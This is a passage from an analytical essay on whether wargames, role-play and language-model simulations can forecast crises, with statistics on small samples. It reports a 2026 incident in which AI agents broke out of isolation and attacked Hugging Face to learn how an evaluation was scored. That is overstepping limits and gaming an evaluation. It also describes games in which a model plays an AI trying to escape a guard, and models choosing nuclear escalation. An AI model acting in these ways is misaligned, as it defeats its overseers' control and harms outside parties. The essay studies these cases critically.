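However, role-play can sometimes predict decisions. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes how Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, used role-play to learn how competitors would behave in a new market. Its executives played the managers of the generating companies, but ignored the results because they were so different from what the executives expected. A manager later said that the role-play "had already foretold the future" and that ignoring it had hurt the company.

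That is one success, which the manager recalled afterwards. Green's experiments are much better evidence. He took real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise and disguised some of the details. Some students received roles, read a description of the conflict and acted it out until they reached a decision, which Green counted as a forecast. Others read the description and chose the most likely decision from a list, as did game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically. Across six conflicts, 64% of the role-play forecasts were correct, compared with 37% for the game theorists and 28% for the students who did not role-play.

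*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts and dropped one in which the parties did not interact. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts in the combined results.

| Conflict | Random choice | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seeking government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
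| American football players' share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in new steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria's dispute over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
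| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-players were more accurate than game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen about once in 256 attempts (0.5⁸). The most common role-play result was correct for seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. Game theorists who had more experience or spent longer on the task did no better. Before hearing the results, 77 people with an interest in conflicts gave median estimates of 50% accuracy for game theorists and 40% for role-players.

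J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote on Knowledge at Wharton that he had never encountered another forecasting method with improvements as large as those from role-playing. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) argues that the first study was probably biased towards the game theorists, because they had volunteered, while many of the students took part in class and may not have taken it seriously. The paper also describes an earlier role-play about a publishing contract, which gave a 42% chance that the parties would cancel it, compared with 12% from people using their own judgement. The parties did cancel. Most of the role-players wrongly reached an agreement, but the role-play still gave a much better warning.

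Armstrong was not neutral. He had used role-play to forecast decisions, and three of the conflicts came from his earlier research. With the editor's permission, he had also told Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers. Armstrong then recalculated the results without the conflict that had no interaction, which reduced the game theorists' accuracy from 37% to 28% and the role-players' only from 64% to 61%. There is a sensible reason to exclude that conflict, but the exclusion would be more convincing if he had made it before seeing the results. Armstrong wanted someone who favoured game theory to repeat the work.

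Other critics suggested that game theorists might do better with different kinds of conflict. Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, maintained that such concerns did not threaten his conclusion, and the three new conflicts partly tested this. The game theorists' accuracy improved to 39% on those, but role-players reached 63%. Green acknowledges that eight conflicts is still a small sample and the game theorists may not have built formal models. For most of the conflicts, he or others also wrote the list of possible decisions after the real one was known, whereas a forecaster facing an unresolved crisis can't be sure the list includes the right answer.

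This last problem is much worse for AI exercises. Green's role-players started from a real dispute and had to predict one decision, whereas players in an AI exercise start from an invented crisis and may have to predict several. If they had a 62% chance of predicting each of four decisions, independently of the others, they would get the whole sequence right only 15% of the time (0.62⁴), even if the exercise started from the right situation.

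Green's results do support a narrower use. If two companies and a government were already in a dispute over an escaped AI, a role-play might be a good way to forecast their next decision. Armstrong (2001) recommends in *Role Playing* that the role-play match the real situation in important respects and that players be somewhat similar to the people they represent. An exercise can meet the second condition for company executives but not for a superintelligence, because no player is similar to one.

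Interaction between the parties also seems to matter for accuracy. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, asked people to forecast decisions by thinking about how each side would see the conflict. This did not improve their accuracy, even though some were postgraduate students at a naval college. Novices who acted out the same nine conflicts were 60% accurate. In Robot Insurgency, US officials discuss what China might do while nobody plays China, so their guesses about Beijing are closer to role thinking than to acting out the conflict. Intelligence Rising and the *AI 2027* exercise include interaction between the parties, but their outcomes also depend on invented technology and the facilitator's rulings.

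### What four runs or 43 runs can establish

In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, the group wanted to cooperate with China. Four runs are too few to show that nearly every group would. If only 40% of groups wanted to cooperate, all four would still want to about 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴). The 95% confidence interval for the share of groups that would want to cooperate therefore extends from about 40% to 100%, since it excludes only rates so low that they would produce this result less than 2.5% of the time.

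If an outcome occurs in all *n* runs of an exercise, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate has a lower limit of 0.025 to the power of 1/*n*. That limit is 80% for 17 runs, the number of Intelligence Rising games with a completed form. For all 43 games it is 92%, so even the same outcome in every game would be compatible with a true rate of 92%. The facilitators mostly described frequencies in words, so readers can rarely calculate an interval for the actual results.

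These figures assume that the runs are independent, but they are not, because the same people designed and ran the games and invited or attracted similar players. In the extreme case, if a rule forced the same result every time, 43 games would give no more information than one. For a milder illustration, suppose three facilitators each ran about 14 of the 43 games, and the correlation between games with the same facilitator was 0.3. The standard correction divides 43 by 1 + (14.3 − 1) × 0.3, or about 5, which leaves the equivalent of roughly nine independent games and reduces the lower limit from 92% to about 66%.

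A small number of games is especially unhelpful for estimating the risk of rare disasters such as nuclear war. If an event happens in 2% of games, there is about a 92% chance that it won't occur in four games (0.98⁴), and still a 42% chance that it won't occur in 43.

A larger sample would narrow the interval, and automated players could make very large samples practical, but the interval would still describe only the game. If a designer makes theft unrealistically easy, a thousand runs will only give a more precise estimate of how often players steal under that condition.

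Rubel warns against counting how often something happens across different games. In his example, several ships of the same type sink in two naval games. The count could suggest a weakness in the ships, even though the umpires in one game might have sunk them only to see how commanders reported losses. He also criticises a military system that gave more weight to findings that recurred between games. The system mainly recorded senior experts' comments, and organisers kept inviting the same experts, so one person's favourite opinion could look like a repeated result.

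RAND plans to look for trends within a scenario once it has run that scenario enough times, and may also compare different scenarios. Counting outcomes is easier to justify when the scenario stays the same. Rogue agents in Robot Insurgency and a failed safety roll in Intelligence Rising might both count as loss of control, but the rogue agents are scripted and the failed roll depends on a die, so adding them together would not measure how often AI escapes.

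### Selected players and low stakes

Selection can bias a result even in a very large sample. Suppose 90% of people who worry about AI would seek an agreement with China, compared with 50% of everyone else. If four in five players are worried about AI, 82% of all players will seek an agreement. If only one in five members of a real cabinet is worried, 58% of the cabinet will. Running more games with the same invitation list will only bring the average closer to 82%.

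Organisers can reply that they want informed people, and that a real president would probably call in some of the same experts. Green's results also suggest that players don't need to be very senior, since students did well at predicting decisions by governments and company boards. But those decisions involved pay, money and national interests, which most people understand. How someone handles a warning about superintelligence may depend much more on whether they already believe it could exist.

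Low stakes also affect how players behave. Rubel finds that players are usually more aggressive than they would be in reality, partly because no commander complains when they take unnecessary risks. In Cold War games, American players often left groups of ships carrying landing forces exposed and lost them.

If players tend to be more aggressive than people would be in a real crisis, a game in which they attack is weaker evidence about the real future than one in which they hold back. The frequent late attacks in Intelligence Rising should therefore count for less than a decision to pause would.

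Perla and McGrady argue that players become emotionally involved in a game because they have to act and explain themselves to others, unlike someone who reads a novel or watches a film. They acknowledge that no game can produce the full stress of a real emergency. Emotional involvement can mislead players, because they can become just as convinced by a false assumption as by a true one. A game can also mislead when its designers leave out misconduct or incompetence on their own side because they find it too embarrassing to imagine.

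### Designers, sponsors and Millennium Challenge

The best-known dispute about interference in a wargame concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military exercise that cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people. It combined computer simulation with live forces to test new ways of fighting. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, commanded the opposing side, a fictional state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that US forces could not intercept them, then attacked with missiles and small boats. In the simulation, the attack sank 16 American ships, including an aircraft carrier.

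The organisers restored the fleet and restarted play. They also restricted Van Riper, for example by making him reveal some of his air defences. He gave up command of his side and complained that the organisers had scripted an American victory. The organisers had practical reasons to continue, since thousands of troops were waiting to train and the exercise had much else to test. Van Riper's critics have questioned whether his boats and couriers could have done in reality what the simulation allowed.

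Millennium Challenge could still have been useful after the organisers restored the ships. Rubel defends a similar decision in a Japanese wargame before the Battle of Midway in 1942. The dice had given American bombers a very improbable hit on an aircraft carrier, and the umpires brought it back. The more serious mistake was ignoring somebody who asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet. The question threatened a plan that depended on surprise, and the planners did not even add searches of the area. The organisers of Millennium Challenge could reasonably restart the game, but a victory after they had restricted the enemy was poor evidence that the new methods worked.

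The people running a game can influence its result by putting pressure on the players. Rubel watched a US naval game in 2000 that was supposed to test rapid decision-making. Pressure from the directors made the experts playing the national leadership decide quickly and aggressively, which let the commanders strike first and win. The official assessment praised their speed, but a real president might have taken much longer. An AI exercise could make the same mistake if the facilitator approved every emergency order immediately and the report then concluded that officials can contain an AI within hours.

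Rubel recommends that someone with no stake in the result sponsor the game, or at least analyse it. Even an outside contractor may have a stake, if it hopes for more work and so avoids disappointing the client. The same approach would suit AI exercises, because their organisers often want players to take AI risk seriously.

### When a forecast and a game support each other

The *AI 2027* team's later games start from a forecast that its earlier games helped to shape, so readers could easily count the same judgement twice. Suppose the team thinks there is a 60% chance that China will steal a leading model. If the designers then start every game with the theft, every game will include it, but that gives no new evidence about how likely the theft is.

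A game that ends in superintelligence does not show that superintelligence is near, because the game's pace comes from the forecast it is built on. A player who thinks that pace is far too fast usually has to accept it during play, but can dispute it in the debrief.

The games can still test parts of the forecast that the designers leave open. If the forecast relies on a president ignoring warnings, and players in that role keep taking them seriously, the designers have a reason to reconsider. The test would be better with players who had not read the forecast. A surprising result is also more informative than an expected one, because the designers are less likely to have built it into the rules. The project's exercises have ended in many different ways, so the forecast does not determine everything the players do.

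### What a controlled wargame looks like

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing one fact and comparing what players do. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer did this in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), a study with 580 players. Teams played the leaders of a fictional nuclear-armed country in a crisis with a rival. The researchers created four versions of the game by varying whether the players' own nuclear command system had a weakness that hackers could exploit, and whether the players had a way to hack the rival's system.

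The games provided little support for the common fear that a country worried about its own weakness would launch its nuclear weapons before it lost control of them. Being able to hack the rival was more dangerous, because it encouraged teams to attack the rival's nuclear forces. Some teams with a weakness also wanted to automate their weapons or let commanders launch them without further permission, which could make an accidental war more likely.

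Comparing versions of an exercise helps because many biases affect every version. If players are too aggressive, they will probably be so both with and without the ability to hack. The difference between the two versions can still be informative, even if the overall rate of attack is too high. It would be misleading only if the bias were stronger in one version, perhaps because players enjoyed trying a new cyberweapon.

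The number of teams also limits what an exercise can show. If each team had five members, 580 players would make up about 116 teams, with 58 on each side of either comparison. The margin of error for a difference between two rates near 50% would be about 18 percentage points. With only four runs of each version, almost nothing short of a complete split would be convincing. If three of the four groups in one version chose to attack and none did in the other, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about one time in seven.

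The researchers call the study quasi-experimental because it was still only partly an experiment. Even that much control meant giving up a lot of realism, since they had to use a fictional country and a simple crisis and keep everything else the same. A similar game about AI might vary only whether officials could talk to the escaped system. It could show whether communication makes them slower to shut down data centres, but it would leave out most of what makes the *AI 2027* exercise interesting.

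### Exercises and the events of 2026

METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored.

Calls for slower development followed. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six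 weeks.

| What players or designers expected | What happened in 2026 | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents attack outside networks without an order to do so | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Good |
| Governments depend on the developer for information | Policymakers relied largely on voluntary disclosure | Good |
| Officials struggle to identify the attacker and suspect China | OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible | Poor |
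| Rogue agents spread worldwide and threaten essential services | The break-in did not lead to this | Poor |
| Companies talk about safety but keep racing | Their leaders called for a slowdown, and Anthropic delayed one training run | Mixed |

The break-in makes it harder to dismiss Robot Insurgency's opening as science fiction, since agents did attack an outside company on their own initiative. It provides much less support for the game's second turn, in which agents seize factories and damage armed forces around the world. It also doesn't test the players' fear of mistaking an AI for China, because OpenAI could identify the agents as coming from its own evaluation. Agents running on a stolen or openly available model might be much harder to trace.

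The calls for a slowdown are a partial surprise for anyone who relied on Intelligence Rising, where no team delayed deployment because of immediate safety concerns. But players were deciding whether to deploy AGI at the end of a race, whereas Anthropic postponed training an earlier model. A six-week delay is about 6% of the game's two-year turn, so it would barely show up in play. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Readers could therefore see the delay as an exception to racing or a first step toward cooperation, depending on what they already expected from companies.

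People also disagree about whether the break-in was a loss of control. In Mapping Ignorance's *The 'WarGames' problem* (2026), the law professor Deven Desai argues that AI agents do not "go rogue". He says software pursues its goal by any available route if nobody has set proper limits, and he thinks talk of rogue agents makes companies seem less responsible than they are. The same incident could therefore count as a match for an exercise about misaligned AI or, on Desai's view, as evidence of careless engineering.

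The break-in does little to settle that dispute because it was plausible under both explanations. Suppose someone starts out thinking the two are equally likely. If a break-in had an 80% chance under misalignment and a 60% chance under careless engineering, the incident should raise their belief in misalignment only from 50% to 57% (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6)). An event that was very unlikely under just one of the explanations would be much stronger evidence.

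Choosing matches afterwards makes exercises look more accurate than they are. If a series contained 20 independent events, each with a 10% chance of resembling something in the next year's news, the chance of at least one match would be 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). Someone searching the news for an example of nearly any small failure could probably find one. Desai lists other intrusions by Anthropic's and Google's systems, and cites an Axios report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving their agents.

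The AI Futures Project can grade its written forecast because it published dated predictions before the events. Players' worries and a facilitator's list of possible endings are much harder to grade. The nine games Epstein studied can't be used to test prediction either, because their designers already knew about the break-in when they wrote them.

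## Can language models replace the players?

Schneider and her co-authors needed 580 people to compare four versions of one nuclear crisis. With language models as players, a researcher could run each version hundreds of times and change a single fact between versions, without recruiting anyone. This would solve the problem of having too few runs, which weakens most human exercises on AI. But a model's decisions could be evidence about people, about the text the model learned from, or only about the model.

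Models also let researchers replay a single decision. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) suggests pausing a simulated crisis just before a possible escalation and rerunning it many times. A model can start from the same position each time, without remembering earlier attempts as human players would.

### How a simulated exercise works

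*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a free program for running text-based exercises. Each language-model player gets a persona, such as a lawyer or a head of state, and a record of events so far. The program then prompts the player for an action. Another model, called the control, turns the players' plans into an account of what happens next, and the program adds this to the record. Designers can give players different records if some facts are secret, and a person can take over any role.

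In one test, a single model stood in for the whole group in HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise about AI incidents in an organisation. It finished in under a minute, while a small group of people might need 20 minutes or more. The simulation saves some of that time by leaving out the discussion. If a company's lawyer and engineer disagree about who may switch a system off, an exercise can expose the problem, but one model answering for both may never reveal it.

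Hogan and Brennen also simulated a dispute between two fictional countries. They told "dove" leaders to avoid war at all costs and "hawk" leaders to pursue national aims even if that meant war. Fighting broke out in 1 of 20 runs with two doves, 4 of 20 with one hawk, and 14 of 20 with two hawks. The difference between 1 and 4 could easily be chance, but the jump to 14 is unlikely to be. The result shows that the models followed their instructions, but the rates don't measure how often real hawks start wars, and Hogan and Brennen warn against relying on the raw probabilities.

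Other simulations give the players a fixed list of actions and use rules to work out the results. This makes thousands of runs easy to count and compare, but the designer's list and scoring influence every run.

### Early experiments with model-run states

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports that early US military attempts to replace human players with computer models led to more "rational" play but also more use of nuclear weapons. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites the scholar Emery's suggestion that this may be because abstract, computer-assisted games hide the human and ethical consequences of a decision.

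Rivera and colleagues had five language models act as national leaders, with options from trade agreements to nuclear attack. Another model worked out the consequences of their actions. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only one that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. A policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, presents this as a sign that such training matters. That is plausible, but because only one model lacked the training, other differences between the five could explain the result.

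Lamparth and colleagues compared teams simulated by language models with 214 national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to a summary by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed. The models also failed to reflect meaningful differences between opponents. Hogan and Brennen present their hawk and dove personas as evidence that personas can affect play. However, an instruction to avoid war at all costs is much easier to follow than a description of someone's career, from which the model has to infer how that person would behave.

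### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, a model assesses the situation and predicts its opponent's next move. It then announces an intention and chooses an action, which may differ from what it announced. The 30 possible actions range from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. Occasionally an accident makes an action more extreme than the model intended, and only that model's side knows it was an accident.

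Payne reports that at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, or 95%. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert, in 95% of games as well. Individual players used tactical nuclear weapons less often. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%, for an average of 76%. If two players each have an independent 76% chance of using them, at least one will do so in about 94% of games (1 − 0.24²). The only game without tactical nuclear use was the 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself.

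The count may also include some games in which nobody used a nuclear weapon. Payne's scale places a threat of strategic nuclear attack above actual tactical use, so a player who went straight to the threat would apparently be counted as having crossed the threshold for tactical use. In one game, Claude chose this threat because it stayed "below actual nuclear use". All-out nuclear war happened three times, and in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level and an accident raised it.

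The rules reward escalation. The side that chooses the more extreme action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins the game. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. Payne suggests that training may make models unable to give in, or that they treat every concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under these rules, a concession loses territory and earns little in return.

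The role descriptions may also have contributed. They presented one leader as unpredictable and very willing to take risks, and in some scenarios the attacker was told that the opportunity might not come again. Payne replies that every model played both sides and kept its own style. This is good evidence that the models differ from each other, but weaker evidence about how aggressive they would be with calmer roles and different scoring.

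GPT-5.2 changed most between scenarios. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline but won six of eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least this uneven in favour of the deadline games would occur about 3% of the time. But the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, so something else in the scenarios could explain part of the change. The late attacks resemble those in Intelligence Rising, but the rules of both games may encourage them, so the similarity doesn't show that models think like people.

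### Does escalation come from the model or the game?

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected their models to escalate as Payne's had. They simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, and let the players set their own aims and describe their own moves. The countries carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second version, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and there were not even demonstrations. Nuclear strikes began only in the third version, when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

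They suggest that escalation depends on the objectives in the game rather than the model's disposition, but they ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they can't be sure. Their game also differed from Payne's in having no set goals at first and no fixed list of moves. A fairer test would use four versions of the game, covering every combination of a set goal or no goal with a fixed list of moves or free choice. Running each version 50 times, for 200 games in total, would measure the average effect of either change to within about 14 percentage points. That many games would be very expensive with human teams, but the experiment is well suited to models.

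In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) blame the text that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less about accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials express more doubt in private discussions, but few of these reach the training data.

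The two explanations are compatible. An order to settle a dispute on one's own terms might lead a model to draw on coercive strategies in its training data, while a model without that order might not need them. Real governments have objectives too, so League and Dawson's third version is not necessarily the least realistic. Designers mainly need to consider whether the objective leaves room for compromise. A leader told to keep the country safe could accept a partial settlement, but one told to win the whole province could not.

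### Models as rival AI companies

Studies in which models play AI companies are harder to find than studies of nuclear crises. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) uses model agents in a game about regulation. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an AI race, with models playing a simple game that people had already played in an earlier experiment.

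In each round, two companies choose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice advances a company by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, but the players don't know when it will end. The company in front wins 100 points, on top of a small payment each round. But it may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, and this risk is greater the more often it chose unsafe development. The company behind doesn't face this risk.

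Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the risk is at its highest setting, where a winner who always chose unsafe development has a 90% chance of a setback. If both companies always play safe, they tie and get 59 points each. If one company makes a single unsafe choice, it wins with only a 10% chance of a setback, for an expected 99 points (0.9 × 110.4). If it makes unsafe choices in every round, its expected score is only about 12. The best response to a rival that always plays safe is therefore to make just enough unsafe choices to win, so an unsafe choice in this game doesn't necessarily mean that the player is reckless.

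The table compares people with six of the seven models in the main comparison. The last three columns group players by how their choices developed over the whole race.

| Player | Unsafe choices in first five rounds | Cautious starters | Aggressive starters who respond to their rival | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 78% | 21% | 2% |
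| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% | 33% | 15% |
| People | 56% | 39% | 50% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 2% | 78% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 0% | 83% | 17% |

GPT-5.4-nano comes within two points of the human average but uses a different mix of strategies. A researcher who checked only the average would wrongly conclude that it was a good substitute. Most of the other models vary far less than people do, so a thousand runs of one of them might explore fewer strategies than a few dozen human games. A designer could combine several models to imitate human variety. But the designer would need human results to choose the right combination, and one that fits this game might not fit a treaty negotiation.

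People and models also react to different things. The rival's previous choice best predicted what people did next. The gap between the two companies best predicted what GPT-5-nano did, and the level of risk best predicted what two of the Gemini models did.

Changing the descriptions of the players can even reverse a finding, such as whether companies make more unsafe choices when they are leading or when they are last. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the researchers described the companies' executives as very willing to take risks, it made unsafe choices 50% of the time when it was last and 63% when it was leading.

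Pham and colleagues also checked whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Larger models may do much better, but the researchers did not run this full check on them. Without such a check, researchers could mistake a model's arithmetic errors for strategy. Even if software keeps the score, as it did here, a player who misunderstands the score may still make a poor decision.

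The small model was also sensitive to wording. The researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told the same game through different stories. Six of the stories changed how the model played when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe. The model had failed the comprehension test for this version, so its choices are poor evidence of how it would handle a race it understood.

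The race contains no treaty and no AI that could escape, so its results are a reason for caution about using models as players but provide little evidence about how a loss-of-control crisis would unfold.

### Evidence about people, texts or advisers

Panda and Reddie argue that language models playing wargames provide data on models, not people. They think treating such a simulation as a wargame is a category error, because wargames exist to study human judgement. A human player brings professional habits and private doubts, and can explain them in the debrief. A model can also give reasons, but they may not match what a president or chief executive would have thought.

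Payne is more hopeful and thinks models could become a powerful tool for studying crises if researchers first establish where the models' reasoning matches people's and where it differs. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) takes a narrower approach, using model agents to explore theories of international relations without claiming that the agents mirror leaders or states.

The results so far support Panda and Reddie's view on replacing human players, since even the model closest to people's average in a simple race played differently from them. But researchers could still succeed in calibrating models for particular questions. For instance, they could give models the Robot Insurgency briefing and ask them to predict what the next group of officials will recommend. If the predictions were accurate for many new groups, models could help choose which versions of the exercise are worth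 running with people. The human results would have to be unpublished so that a model couldn't repeat a report it had read.

The same problem affects games about AI takeover. A model may have been trained on *AI 2027*, accounts of earlier exercises and a lot of fiction about rogue machines. If it then plays out a race that ends in disaster, it may be reproducing those texts. Ten models trained on the same texts would not produce ten independent results. A test of models would need to disguise its scenarios more thoroughly than Green disguised his historical conflicts, because models have been trained on far more text than his role-players had read.

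Simulations are most directly relevant to how AI advisers would behave. If officials ask a model for advice in a crisis, its tendency to recommend escalation matters even if no person shares it. Peter Rautenbach, writing for the European Leadership Network, expects people to keep the final say over nuclear weapons in large nuclear states, but thinks it is vital to identify where AI could dangerously influence their decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that two countries might sign a treaty while each relies on its own model for military decisions, and neither could verify that the other's model would avoid a catastrophic escalation.

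To study models as advisers, however, researchers need people in the game. In Payne's simulation, the models were the leaders, and nobody could reject their plans. A better experiment would give some human teams a model's advice and compare their decisions with those of teams without it. The model would also have to behave as it does in ordinary use, and the title of a 2026 paper, *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, suggests that it might not.

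People can also play against a model, as members of Congress did with Red Kraken. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes a game about an Arctic conflict in which a model played Russia against a NATO team. The designers made the model weigh its aims against each other and produce one national decision per turn. They wanted to evaluate the AI opponent itself, which is a sensible first step because a NATO team that beats an unrealistic Russia may learn the wrong lesson.

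### An AI in the role of the AI

A language model has some advantages over a human in playing an escaped AI. It works quickly, covers many subjects and can run as several copies with the same instructions, which are all hard for a human player to imitate. But it is not a superintelligence, and nobody knows whether its goals would match a future system's.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a game about a fictional company close to building AGI. One model, called Houdini, plays the company's AI and tries to gain trust and escape. Another plays a guard who tries to stop it. After five steps, a third model acting as narrator decides whether the escape succeeded. The researchers ran 50 games for each pairing of models.

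Stronger models did not win more often as Houdini, possibly because the models all used similar strategies. The sample may also have been too small to show some differences. With 50 games per pairing, the margin of error on the difference between two success rates near 50% is about 20 percentage points. The narrator's judgement is another possible cause. If the narrator accepts any plausible story about tricking an employee, a brilliant plan may do no better than an ordinary one.

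Role-playing an escape is also very different from escaping. A model can write that it has copied itself to another company's servers without having to find a password or avoid a security team. Its willingness to try is weak evidence of its real goals, because the researchers told it to escape. The researchers left out Claude 3.5 Haiku because it refused to play, but its refusal does not show what it would do with a real opportunity to escape.

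A misaligned model might have a reason to play badly, since a good performance would show people which defences to build. Researchers can't rule this out from the score, but they can still use the model as a source of ideas. If it proposes 100 escape plans and security specialists find that three would work on a company's actual systems, those three are useful whatever the model's motives. Researchers can't infer much from the other 97 about how likely an escape is.

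### When could a simulation inform policy?

AI researchers Mark Riedl and Glenn Matlin argued in September 2026 that no game played by language models should inform policy without an auditable safety case. Such a case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, backed by evidence that outsiders can check.

A government choosing between two drafts of an AI treaty could have models play 1,000 games with each. The margin of error on each success rate would be only about three percentage points, which could make the result look very reliable. A safety case would have to show that the models interpreted each draft's requirements correctly, and that the better draft still won after small changes in wording or a switch to other models. It would also have to include tests of the adjudicator, since a model judge can give different rulings when rerun, as happened in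 Epstein's games. Some human negotiators would also need to play both drafts to see whether they preferred the one that did better in the model games.

People who build and run these simulations already accept parts of this. Payne wants calibration against human reasoning, and League and Dawson want controlled comparisons and enough runs to measure errors. They could fairly object that most human exercises would also fail such an audit. Officials still use those exercises, often after only a few runs. But human players can complain in the debrief that a scenario is absurd, while models may play it a thousand times without objecting. It is therefore reasonable to hold models to a stricter standard when their results will be used to forecast or to choose a policy.

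Language models can help with work that people can check directly. Panda and Reddie recommend using them to write scenarios, prepare answers to players' likely questions, suggest how an opponent might respond and search the notes afterwards. A designer could also run a draft exercise 100 times with models before inviting anyone. If the models keep finding a way to shut down the escaped AI in the first turn, the designer can check whether the scenario has a loophole and fix it.

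## What do nuclear and pandemic exercises teach?

AI crisis exercises are too new for anyone to check many of their lessons against real events. Nuclear exercises go back about 70 years, and several pandemic exercises took place shortly before COVID-19, so historians and official inquiries have been able to compare what players did with what happened later.

### Rival games at RAND

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (John Emery, 2021) compares the competing Cold War games that two divisions of RAND built in the mid-1950s. The mathematicians built theirs first. Their players jointly managed 19 countries with very simple economies, under fixed rules, and could see each other's boards. A hydrogen bomb attack usually did a known amount of damage. A first strike destroyed 50% of the target's capital and 30% of both its population and its armed forces. In one game, the United States and the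 Soviet Union opened by bombing each other, and the player who controlled an artificial Middle East then occupied both.

RAND's social scientists thought this design was ridiculous. Herbert Goldhamer, Hans Speier and their colleagues ran four rounds of their own game between February 1955 and April 1956. Regional specialists played the governments and could attempt anything plausible for their country. Referees ruled on the moves and sometimes leaked secret ones to the other side. A committee called "Nature" introduced events that no government controlled, such as famines and the deaths of leaders. The last round occupied 13 people, including three senior US diplomats, nearly full-time for a month.

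Nobody used nuclear weapons in any of the four rounds. W. P. Davison of RAND recalled that players felt a "crushing responsibility", and that people who had called for bold policies in print usually played cautiously. Emery argues that the realism of the second game engaged players' emotions and made them hold back. That is plausible, but the two games also had different players, rules and lengths. In the mathematicians' game, a country could lose almost a third of its people and keep playing, so players had less reason to show restraint. The comparison is better evidence that a game's design can make catastrophe seem tolerable than that emotion prevents it.

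In *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (1959), the designers Goldhamer and Speier recommend such games for education, for trying out strategies and for finding research problems. Lincoln Bloomfield, a former State Department official, adapted their approach at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 1958 he had ten teams of senior scholars and officials spend three days on a crisis that began with a coup in Poland. In *Political Gaming* (1959), Bloomfield judged that the games had succeeded most clearly as education. He considered prediction the boldest claim made for them, partly because Americans might not react as the foreigners they were playing would. He also wanted teams to write down their goals and expectations before play, so that the debrief could show where they had been wrong.

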